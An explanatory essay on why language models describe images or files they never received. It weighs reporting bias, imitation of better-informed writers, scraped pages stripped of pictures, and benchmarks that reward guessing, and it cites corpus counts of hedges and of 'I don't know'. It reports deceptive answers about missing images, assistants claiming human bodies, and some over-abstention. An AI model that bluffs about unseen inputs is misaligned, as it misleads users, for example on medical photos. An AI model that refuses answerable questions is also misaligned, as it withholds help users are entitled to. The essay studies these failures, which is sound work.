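# Why human-written text rarely shows a writer admitting they cannot see or read something, and what language models learn from it

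## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions about material that never reached them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a mole in a photo looks dangerous, but the photo fails to upload. The model often describes an irregular border and uneven colour and advises a visit to a dermatologist, when it could reply that it has no photo. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) warns of a melanoma diagnosis arising this way. In its tests, the leading models of late 2025 confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average. Newer models appear to do better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model invented nothing on 93.8% of prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders.

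The failure extends beyond images. In *Improving Trust*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a musician recounts typing "How's about this then?" and sending the message before attaching a new recording. ChatGPT replied with a detailed critique of the melody, vocal confidence, production and effects. When the musician objected, ChatGPT acknowledged that it had responded as though the file had been uploaded. So the model was able to write the admission, although a model inclined to agree with its user would have written it after the objection anyway. The musician suggested an automatic check that asks for the file whenever a message implies an attachment and none is present. This would catch a missing file, but not a blurred photo or the wrong one.

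One proposed explanation is that models learn from text in which people rarely admit they can't see or read something. People who write about a photo have nearly always seen it, and people who can't open a file tend to close the window and write nothing. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this kind of gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. If the gap is wide, human writing will contain few sentences such as "I can't read this" or "the file isn't here", and models trained on it may seldom produce them.

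### How a model comes to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text receives a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and the vertical bar means "given". Because each probability depends on the preceding tokens, the model learns how often a sentence follows a particular kind of context, and a sentence that is very rare overall may still be likely in the right context.

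A base model has had only pretraining, and it continues any document in whatever way is probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a base model into an assistant. The developers format the input as a dialogue and have the model write the assistant's turn. In post-training, they train it further, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging inaccurate or harmful ones. On this account, the assistant is still something like a character, which the model builds from the people and fictional figures in its pretraining data. An overconfident reply could therefore come from either pretraining or post-training.

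A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Typically, one component converts the image into a series of vectors, which are placed in the input alongside the tokens of the question. If an upload fails and the application doesn't insert an error notice, the model receives only the text, such as "does this mole look dangerous?", which implies a photo. To reply correctly, the model must detect that the image is missing and also say so, and it could do the first without doing the second.

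### Statements of inability and what resembles them

A statement of inability is a sentence in which a writer or model says that it cannot perceive, read, access or know something. A perceptual inability is a failure to see, hear or read an input because it is absent, degraded or of a kind the writer or model cannot process, as in "I can't make out the label in this photo." An informational inability is a lack of the facts, file or context that an answer requires, as in "I don't know how long you have had the mole, so I can't tell whether it has grown." The two overlap when a whole document is missing, but they place different demands on a model. The model may have learned a missing fact in pretraining, but it cannot have learned there what a mole looks like in a photo taken this morning.

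A hedge differs from an admission of inability because it still makes a claim, though a weaker one, as in "This is probably a harmless mole." If the photo failed to upload, that sentence is hardly better than a confident one, since "probably" still implies that somebody looked. Human writing could be full of hedges like "perhaps" and "I think" and contain almost no admissions of inability, so the number of hedges is weak evidence about the number of admissions.

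Safety refusals cause more confusion because the wording can be nearly identical. A model that says "I can't help you alter this prescription" is declining because the request is harmful. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish safety refusal, where a model declines for safety even when it is capable of complying, from abstention, where it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Grounds for abstention include missing evidence, false premises, underspecified problems and gaps in knowledge.

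*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention more broadly, as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm. Its example of a border case, partial abstention, is "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", which combines a statement of inability with a hedged guess. This broad usage suits a survey of everything that stops a chatbot from answering, but it fits the present hypothesis poorly, because a model could learn to decline every dangerous request and still describe photos it never received. From here on, abstention means only declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the evidence is missing.

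A statement of inability can also be false. Marks and colleagues consider a model told to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential. The model can honestly say "I can't say", but "I don't know" would be a lie. They expect that training a model to give the false answer would make it more likely to lie elsewhere.

A mirage occurs when a model confidently describes an image it was not given, or answers a question as if it had seen one. Asadi and colleagues distinguish a mirage, which falsely assumes there is an image, from the usual kind of hallucination, where a model gets details wrong about something it did receive, for example by adding an object to a picture. The opposite error is false abstention, where a model declines to answer even though it has the input and knowledge it needs, for example by saying it cannot see a photo that is present, sharp and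 well lit. To provoke either error, researchers use counterfactual inputs, which are test or training items that keep the question the same but remove or change the image or text behind it.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis combines three claims, about scarcity, cause and remedy, and any of them can be wrong while the others hold.

The scarcity claim is that statements of inability are rare in the text models learn from. In principle, researchers could settle this by counting such statements, without training a model, but for a long time they had little means of doing so. Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention in pretraining, and urged others to study how examples of abstention are distributed in pretraining text and how that distribution affects a model's ability to abstain.

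The causal claim is that this rarity makes models overconfident by default. The claim could be false even if counts show that such admissions are as rare as expected, because overconfidence may have other sources. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows for two origins of deceptive answers: deceptive text in the pretraining data, and later training in which fallible graders give high rewards to confident answers. If those rewards cause most of the overconfidence, the rarity of admissions in human-written text may not be a cause.

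The remedy claim is that supplying the missing statements would correct the fault. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks it could not complete, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. On a set of chart questions with every image removed, GPT-5 answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the rewards may not account for the whole improvement. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison of models before and after further training. The training cut mirages on blank or mismatched images from 45–88% to 3–18%, but it also made the models decline some questions they could have answered.

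Training on extra examples may or may not correct the fault, but neither result directly shows whether scarce text caused it. The training could work even if the fault had another cause. If scarcity was the cause, the training could still fail if the model learns the phrase "I can't see an image" but uses it on the wrong occasions.

### Two rates

The claim that such admissions are rare is ambiguous, because it depends on what they are counted against. Suppose a collection has one million forum posts, and in 200 of them the writer is replying about a picture or file that would not open. In 180 of those 200, the writer says so, with phrases such as "the link is dead" or "all I get is a grey box". Admissions then appear in only 0.018% of all posts, even though 90% of the writers who could not see the picture or file admitted it.

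Suppose instead that the million posts include 18,000 by writers who could not open the file, of whom 180 said so and 17,820 bluffed. The overall rate is still 0.018%, but the conditional rate, measured only among writers who could not see the file, drops from 90% to 1%. A search for phrases such as "I can't see the image" would return the same number of hits from both collections, even though most writers who could not see the file admitted it in the first and bluffed in the second.

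This makes the overall rate easy to measure but hard to interpret. The conditional rate is closer to what the hypothesis needs, because models learn what follows a context, but measuring it requires knowing who could not see, and text seldom shows this. A successful bluff, for example, looks exactly like an informed reply. People who could not see and wrote nothing are counted in neither rate, and a model learns nothing from them.

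### Pfau's argument about human abilities

A high conditional rate would seem to rescue the model: if people who cannot see a photo nearly always say so, a good predictor should pick up the habit. Whether it does depends on how the model's own situation looks from the inside of a text. Suppose the first, candid collection also holds 19,800 replies from people who saw the picture they were discussing. A text-only copy of the forum drops the pictures from all 20,000 threads. Every reply now follows the same kind of context, somebody's words about a photo and no photo. If nothing else in the thread gives the game away, and if people who saw the picture never deny it, then

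P(says so | text) = P(could not see | text) × P(says so | could not see) = 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

The second factor still reflects how candid the 200 were, but the first factor has a much larger effect. A model that predicts this forum accurately will therefore answer as though the photo were visible about 99 times in 100.

The AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau makes an informal argument that amounts to extending that first factor from photos to human abilities in general. In a short forum post, *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*, Pfau writes that language models are "gaslit by pretraining into believing they have human affordances". Affordances here are abilities a writer can take for granted, such as good vision, memory that carries over from one occasion to the next, and reliable use of tools. Almost every writer in the pretraining text had these abilities, so pretraining is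 overwhelming evidence that whoever is writing has them, and the model acts as if it had them too. Pfau proposes this as the default explanation for any surprising failure of capability, such as when a model insists it is right while being badly wrong about what an image shows.

Pfau supports the idea by comparing models to people who are colour-blind or who have aphantasia (the inability to form mental images). These people often go years without learning that they differ from everyone else. They talk about colours or about picturing a scene in the same words as other people, and little in ordinary conversation corrects them. The difference shows up in targeted tests, such as the plates of coloured dots in which most people can read a number. Pfau thinks the equivalent for a model would be training and evaluation that target one particular ability and use the model's own outputs.

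Pfau concludes that silly mistakes are only very weak evidence that the present approach to AI has failed, because they may reflect a model's mistaken default assumption about itself. Pfau also concludes that models will not overcome the problem all at once, since each ability needs its own correction. Pfau judged that Google's Gemini 3 had mostly overcome it in vision but still had it in managing memory across conversations.

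Pfau made this argument on a forum and did not test it by counting text or training a model. Some observations fit it. Marks and colleagues collect cases in which assistants describe themselves as human: Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", OpenAI's o3 reported working on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and would deliver goods in person. They attribute these cases, much as Pfau would, to the human characters the model draws on. They also make a recommendation similar to the remedy claim. Developers would probably do well to add pretraining examples of traits that a good assistant needs but fiction seldom depicts, such as comfort with lacking persistent memory.

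But the same authors attribute other odd mistakes, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, to the limits of the underlying model. That explanation competes with Pfau's wherever a model misreads an image it did receive, because the model may simply see badly. The comparison with colour-blindness also fits some failures better than others. A colour-blind person looks at a real scene and misses a distinction within it, much as a model with poor eyesight would. But anyone handed no photo would notice at once, colour-blind or not, so the comparison doesn't fully explain why a model fails to notice a failed upload.

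The argument does imply a prediction about transfer. If each ability needs separate correction, a model that has learned to report missing photos should still review recordings that nobody attached. If the model also reported missing recordings without further training, that would count against Pfau's expectation and suggest that it had learned something more general than a phrase about photos.

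## Arguments for and against a gap in the text causing overconfidence

Pfau's argument is based on what human writers are able to do. Other arguments are based on what writers bother to write down, what happens to their pages afterwards, or what training and testing reward. They lead to different conclusions about whether more admissions of inability in the text would help.

### What writers leave out

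The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow unspoken rules, called maxims. Speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have evidence for (quality), keep to the point (relevance) and express themselves clearly (manner). In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) use the maxims to explain what people omit from captions. Somebody who posts a picture of a dog and a cat has no reason to add "there are no parrots", and negations are rare in the caption collections the researchers counted. The same habit makes "people murder" a more likely phrase than "people breathe", because everyone knows that people breathe.

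People don't write "I can see your photo" before commenting on a mole, because seeing the photo is too ordinary to mention. But if the photo fails to open, that failure is the most useful thing a person asked for an opinion can report, and Grice's maxim of quality rules out describing a picture one hasn't seen. Grice's maxims therefore predict that people will admit the failure when asked directly. By themselves, the maxims give little support to the claim that such admissions are scarce.

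That claim also needs an assumption about who replies. A question on a public forum is addressed to nobody in particular, so people with nothing to offer can ignore it. Suppose 500 people read a question about an obscure film that 20 of them have seen. Eight of the 20 reply with opinions. Of the other 480, two write that they have never heard of it and the rest scroll past. The thread holds eight opinions and two admissions, although 96% of its readers had not seen the film. If someone had sent the question to one of the 480 in a private message, silence would have been rude and the likely reply would have been "haven't seen it". Developers can collect public threads far more easily than private messages.

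Early versions of ChatGPT behaved much as this premise predicts. When a user asked for a review of an invented film in the voice of a famously truthful character, such as Spock, ChatGPT wrote one, although such a character would have said they hadn't heard of the film. This is weak evidence, since the user had asked for fiction. Another case is stronger evidence. ChatGPT would not make up details about one imaginary website, but it described the site confidently when asked to compare it with a second imaginary website. The new request added no information about the site. It differed only in form, and people who publish comparisons of two websites have nearly always visited both.

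The premise is harder to apply to ordinary chat, though, because a conversation with an assistant looks like a one-to-one exchange, where people do admit that they cannot see or read something. If models learned from a meaningful number of such exchanges, they should have learned to admit it too.

### Prose that outlives its picture

Even if a forum's members always admitted when they couldn't see something, the forum could mislead a model trained on a copy without its pictures, as the earlier example showed. Software that turns web pages into training text usually removes pictures, along with attachments and embedded documents.

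A model can imply that its prompt contains text that it doesn't, which some researchers call "offscreen text hallucination". In one example, the prompt introduces a blog post about language models titled "The Future Of NLP" and includes a question about what the post says on the history of the field, but the post itself is missing. The model replies that the post describes rapid progress over recent decades and mentions applications such as machine translation. This likely happens because many training documents had similar gaps, where the missing passage was inside an image or a processing program had removed it.

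This argument doesn't depend on writers being silent or dishonest, because software creates the gap. The picture was there for the writer of the original page, who had no reason to say it was missing. Collecting text from more candid people would therefore not supply that statement, but leaving a marker wherever the software removed something might.

This argument has two limits. First, copying a quotation from the prompt involves quite different internal processing from inventing one, so further training should be able to teach a model to use this difference even if pretraining never did. Second, developers train vision-language models on image-text pairs that still include the pictures, so pages stripped of their images can explain only the habits that the language component learned in text-only pretraining.

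### Copying somebody who knew more

Whether writers stay silent or software strips their pages, the model ends up imitating people who had information that it lacks. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a forum post from the days of GPT-3, gives the general form of the problem. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what human demonstrators did. Let h stand for whatever the human observed and the model cannot. The model's best prediction of the text x is then

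P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

Drawing text from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then writing what a person who had observed it would write. The model's guess is therefore written with that person's confidence, and nothing in the output reveals that it was a guess. In the post's words, the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". The simplest case is a forum stripped of its pictures, where h has two values, "saw the picture" and "did not".

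*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes. A prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the other box holds a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert was told. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

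The model mistakenly treats its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize is. That inference was valid for the expert's choice because the expert knew the location, but the model doesn't. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the box chosen, the model behaves as if P(θ = a | a) = 1. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They remove it by treating the model's output as an intervention, written do(a), so the probability that the prize is in the chosen box stays at P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2.

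A model that has just written "the border is irregular" may be in a similar position. In its training text, that sentence was good evidence that a photo of an irregular mole existed, and the sentences after it discussed biopsies. This could be why mirages often include so much consistent detail.

The example can also show what more admissions of ignorance would do. Suppose the expert gets the tip-off only 80% of the time and otherwise says "I don't know". A model trained on those records will say "I don't know" 20% of the time and confidently open a box the other 80%, because it has learned how often the expert lacked the tip-off, even though the model itself never gets one. More records of the same kind would not correct this, but records that showed whether the expert had received the tip-off would, because the model could then learn what people say when they haven't.

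### Whose ignorance "I don't know" reports

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to factual knowledge in a 2023 talk. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) as teaching it how to use that graph. Suppose one example is a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". This teaches the model to use its stored facts if it already holds this one, but to produce names without any basis if it doesn't. The answer is correct either way, and the people who write the examples can't tell which habit they are teaching because they don't know which facts the model holds.

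Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) expands on Schulman's argument and applies it to models that learn from another model's answers. The student learns to make up facts when the teacher's answers contain facts it doesn't know, and it may also learn to abstain on questions it could answer but the teacher couldn't. A labeller can teach a model to say "I don't know" to a whole category of questions, such as questions about people, but this is a poor substitute for abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer.

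Schulman and Goldberg both conclude that the model also needs reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers. Invented answers are usually wrong and score badly, so over many questions the scores reflect what the model knows, regardless of what the labeller knows. Schulman still wanted fine-tuning data to include expressions of uncertainty, which teach the model how to express uncertainty but not when. Goldberg adds that a model which never produces "I don't know" can never be rewarded for it, so it needs some examples first. On this view, a shortage of admissions in the text could hinder reinforcement learning, but adding more admissions would not be enough to fix overconfidence.

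Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", but readers disputed this in the comments. One cited a figure from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, showing that models trained only on human demonstrations hallucinated less than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Another replied that the figure pooled models of several sizes and that the advantage held only for the largest. A third objected that fine-tuning often changes all of a model's weights, in which case the model might learn that the film is called *Solo*. Goldberg had already granted that memorising a single answer does no harm. The concern is what the model generalises to other questions, which would take an experiment to settle.

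The argument also applies less well to missing inputs than to missing facts. Nobody has a full list of the facts a network has learned, but a developer knows whether a training example includes an image. When there is no image, "I see no photo" is a correct label whatever facts the model has learned, so examples alone might teach a model when to say it. Blurred photos are an intermediate case, because the developer knows how much blur the software added but not how much of the photo the model can still recognize.

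### The price of ignoring the image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers a mathematical account of mirages in two propositions. Let Q be a question, V its image and A the correct answer. Standard training lowers the average of −log p(A | Q, V). The best possible model uses the image, while the best model that ignores it predicts the answer from the question alone. Proposition 1 states that the second model's average loss exceeds the first's by exactly

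H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds for somebody who already has the question.

This can be a small amount. Take questions with two possible answers, and assume that the image always settles which is right, so that H(A | Q, V) = 0. If the question alone lets a model predict the answer 90% of the time, ignoring the image costs

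−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

per question. If the answer is predictable 99% of the time, the cost drops to 0.081 bits. A question that gives no clue would cost a full bit. The more a question's wording gives away, the less training pushes a model to look.

Many questions do contain strong clues to their answers. In the paper's ten domains, which range from chest X-rays to video frames, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions. That figure overstates how well guessing works, since five models get five chances. Seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. According to the paper, these numbers do not estimate I itself.

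Proposition 1 doesn't explain mirages on its own. Whenever I is above zero, the model with the lowest loss uses the image. The proposition also describes a model that ignores an image it has, whereas in the failed upload there is no image. A model that read images very well would avoid the extra loss that comes from ignoring them, but it could still describe a photo that never arrived.

Proposition 2 deals with the absent image. If training never pairs a question with a missing or unrelated image, the loss doesn't depend on how the model would respond to one. The proposition then supposes that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely:

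p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv,

where p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given the question. This is the imitation formula again, with the missing photo in place of h. Suppose that 70% of the training photos that came with the question "does this mole look dangerous?" showed dangerous moles, and that the model reads photos perfectly. With no photo, it will answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, always in the manner of somebody who has looked. It will never report that the photo is missing, because that reply appears nowhere in the average. The paper adds that images enter datasets because they are noteworthy, which would explain why the mirages that Asadi and colleagues recorded lean towards alarming diagnoses.

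However, the averaging is an assumption. If training doesn't constrain how the model responds to a missing image, it could give any response, including "I see no photo", which it could carry over from its text-only pretraining. The scarcity of admissions in text could then matter after all, because the model has to fall back on text. The premise that training never covers bad inputs is also too strong for some models. The paper itself cites VizWiz, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions about images, and LRV-Instruction, which adds instructions about objects that are not in the picture.

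The second proposition seems to matter more. When the researchers trained a model with a loss designed to penalize ignoring the image, but didn't also teach it to decline, it produced mirages about as often as before.

### Errors from flawless text

The main rival explanation gives the scarcity of admissions a much smaller part. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would produce errors even if the text contained no falsehoods and included honest statements of "I don't know". Their proof relates writing to a sorting task. Somebody mixes valid statements and errors in equal numbers, and the model has to tell them apart. It can do this by accepting any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it must be giving substantial probability to errors, and it will sometimes write them. In symbols,

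err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and err_iiv is its error rate on the sorting task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small.

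Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells. For arbitrary facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* the following year. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) consider the conjecture that removing errors from the training text and including abstentions would resolve most hallucinations. They call the conjecture natural but reject it.

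Their theorem allows the text a larger role than this suggests, because it counts one-off facts as a share of all training examples, including admissions of not knowing. Suppose a collection has 100 million statements of birthdays, of which 20 million concern people whose birthday appears only once. The minimum error rate is about 20%. Now add 100 million examples in which the writer doesn't know the birthday, spread across people in proportion to how often they come up. The minimum falls to 20 million out of 200 million, or 10%. But the model now outputs "I don't know" half the time, as often for Einstein as for anyone else, and one in five of the dates it does give is still wrong. It gives fewer dates but is no better at separating the birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't. If the added admissions were mostly about obscure people, as real ones presumably are, a model could learn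 to associate obscure names with "I don't know", and the dates it still gave would be more accurate.

The theorem also assumes that users ask the kinds of questions found in the training text. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as a separate source of error, and a question about an absent photo is likely to be unfamiliar. Their result is therefore more relevant to invented birthdays than to mirages.

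### What tests reward

Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as inevitable only in base models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so later training could in principle remove the problem. They blame its persistence on grading. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever there is any chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know".

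If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is higher than the zero for "I don't know" only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
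| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer only if confidence exceeds | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The 2025 version gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the version in *Nature*. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 survey gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. This incentive to guess can distort comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

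For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy, from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5, so a developer who cared about the accuracy score would leave it out.

Another comparison in the same experiment is more relevant to the role of text. With a one-point penalty for errors and no safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and 0.18 when it did, without any retraining or new examples of admissions. The model could already say "I don't know" and had a limited ability to judge when to say it. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero even when the prompt stated the scoring rules, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

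*Paper close reading*, a commentary on the 2025 version's abstract and introduction, raises a difficulty for the grading explanation. If developers train models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing, it is unclear why hallucination rates at the leading companies have fallen while benchmark scores kept rising. The *Nature* version acknowledges the fall and argues that further progress may depend on better measurement. Grading may therefore slow improvement without being the main influence on how often a model bluffs.

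The commentary's first explanation is a version of the scarcity claim. Text that begins "The birthday of [person] is" continues with a date, and hardly ever with "I don't know". Its second explanation is fallible grading, which OpenAI also named as a possible cause in its GPT-5 system card. The commentary also repeats the paper's opening test, a question about Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 recognised that they didn't know. DeepSeek's chat model invented an answer three times in a row, but admitted ignorance when the prompt offered that option. Like GPT-5 on SimpleQA, it could say it didn't know but didn't do so by default.

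*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay for general readers, places the incentive earlier, in pretraining. It argues that training to predict the next token rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, so a model learns always to guess. But the loss does penalise wrong guesses indirectly, because a model has a fixed amount of probability to distribute, and whatever it gives to a wrong continuation is unavailable for the right one. If people usually wrote "I don't know" at a certain point, a model that gave most of its probability to a date there would incur a higher loss. Next-token prediction favours bluffing only where such admissions are rare, so the essay's argument depends on the claim that writers seldom make them.

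*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports changing rewards as a remedy but doesn't establish the cause of overconfidence. To explain mirages, the grading argument must also assume that a habit of always answering spreads from intact questions to those with missing images. Benchmark questions about images normally come with their images, so describing a missing one neither raises nor lowers a model's score.

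### Where the predictions differ

Researchers can test the argument from silence by counting admissions in different kinds of text. If the argument is right, admissions should be rare in public threads and articles but common in one-to-one exchanges, such as emails about forgotten attachments. If they are rare in those exchanges too, people are less forthcoming than Grice's maxims imply. If the argument from stripped pages is right, models should invent less when their training text marks where software removed an image or a file.

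Comparing base models with the assistants built from them would help show whether overconfidence comes from the training text or from the rewards used in later training. If the cause is that the text contains few admissions of inability, a base model should already be overconfident, most of all in contexts where people seldom make such admissions. If the rewards are the cause, a base model should admit inability about as often as people do in the same context, and the assistant should do so less. A mixed result is possible, since Kalai and colleagues expect base models to make factual errors too.

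Training experiments can test the remedy. Schulman's and Goldberg's reasoning implies that adding more human-written "I don't know"s will make a model use the phrase more often without matching it to what the model knows, so the model should also abstain more often on questions it could have answered. Examples chosen to fit the model's own knowledge, or rewards for its own answers, should work better. Proposition 2 implies that adding more admissions of all kinds will do little to reduce mirages, and that training on questions whose images developers have removed or swapped will do much more. If developers can reliably label which images are missing but not which facts the model lacks, then written examples alone should work better for missing images than for unknown facts such as birthdays.

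## Counting hedges and statements of inability in text

Long before anyone trained a chatbot, linguists studying hedges and stock phrases for other reasons published some of the figures needed to test the argument from silence.

### Hedges and "I don't know" in speech and prose

Hedges are common in academic prose. In *Disciplines and Discourses*, Hyland counted them in 240 research articles from eight disciplines, about 1.4 million words. Hyland searched for 320 words and phrases that might express a writer's stance or address the reader, then checked each match in context to see whether it did. Hedges appeared 14.5 times per 1,000 words. Boosters, which strengthen a claim ("definitely", "prove"), appeared 5.8 times. Marketing papers had the most hedges, at 20.0 per 1,000 words, and mechanical engineering papers had the fewest, at 8.2.

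None of Hyland's nine categories covers statements of inability, but one of the quoted examples includes such a statement. In a biology article, researchers concede that "we lack knowledge about a definitive biological function" for certain gene transcripts, then explain why the transcripts are useful anyway. Hyland quotes this to illustrate how "we" draws the reader in. The researchers are describing a gap in the whole field's knowledge, which is presumably easier to admit in print than a gap in their own.

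Hedges are also an unreliable guide to what a writer knows. A sociologist told Hyland about "building a façade of authority" and wanting to stand behind a claim even when uncertain of it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review evidence that people also hedge out of politeness, especially towards managers, teachers and parents. Ulmer and colleagues also counted expressions of uncertainty in news, scientific preprints, Reddit posts and Project Gutenberg books, and found that their frequency depends heavily on the kind of text. A model's exposure to hedging therefore depends on the mix of training text its developers choose.

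"I don't know" is more likely to be a real admission, and it is far more common in speech. Biber (2009), in *A corpus-driven approach to formulaic language in English*, listed the most frequent four-word sequences in 4.5 million words of American conversation and 5.3 million words of academic prose. The two most frequent in conversation were "I don't know if", at 162 uses per million words, and "I don't know what", at 145. Seven of the listed sequences begin with "I don't know", with a combined 510 uses per million words. Biber gives no figure for "I don't know" itself, but reports that "if" follows it 12% of the time, which implies roughly 1,350 uses per million words.

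The phrase appears nowhere in Biber's list of 94 sequences from academic prose. The nearest entries are impersonal, such as "it is difficult to", at 24 uses per million words. The argument from silence predicts this contrast, but the list probably exaggerates it. Biber also found that conversation tends to repeat fixed strings of words, while academic writing more often uses frames in which one or more words change. Academic writers could admit ignorance in dozens of ways ("remains unclear", "has yet to be explained") without using any one of them often enough for it to make the list. A search for fixed phrases will therefore miss more admissions in academic prose than in speech.

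Counts from speech have the opposite problem, because many of the hits are not admissions. *A few words on corpus linguistics part 2* (Carter, 2011) reports that "I don't know" occurs 642 times per million words in business English and 469 times in spoken academic English. But Lynn Grant's work on British and New Zealand speech, summarised in Linguistics Research Digest's *I don't know* (2013), found that people used the phrase more often to convey feelings or signal how confident they were than to report that they lacked information. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) points out a similar problem in Classical Chinese, where "this foolish minister does not know" is often said out of courtesy.

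A model can also learn to say "I don't know" too often. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) concerns dialogue systems that gave this reply when they could have given a better one. It proposes a test that takes prompts from a system's own training data and compares the score the system gives to "I don't know" with the score it gives to the reply it was trained to give.

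### Certainty and doubt on Stack Exchange

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, made an early count of hedges in text that developers use for training, to explain an odd result with GPT-3. Across four sets of trivia questions, the model averaged 47% accuracy when the prompt included a weakening phrase such as "maybe it's" and 40% when it included a strengthening one such as "I'm certain it's".

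They looked for a cause by searching the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. The table gives their counts per million words. The last row is their total for expressions of certainty, excluding "I know".

| Expressions | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five hedges, including "I think" and "it could be" | 222.3 | 436.2 |
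| Seven expressions of certainty | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I know" alone | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| The other six expressions of certainty | 34.4 | 34.7 |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that people asking questions use the language of certainty while people answering them hedge, and that GPT-3 may have been imitating this pattern. The finding about hedges is solid, since they are more than twice as frequent in answers even without "I think", the most common of the five. But the finding about certainty comes almost entirely from "I know". Without it, expressions of certainty are about equally frequent in questions and answers. In a question, "I know" often leads up to what the writer doesn't know, as in "I know how to open the file, but how do I save it?"

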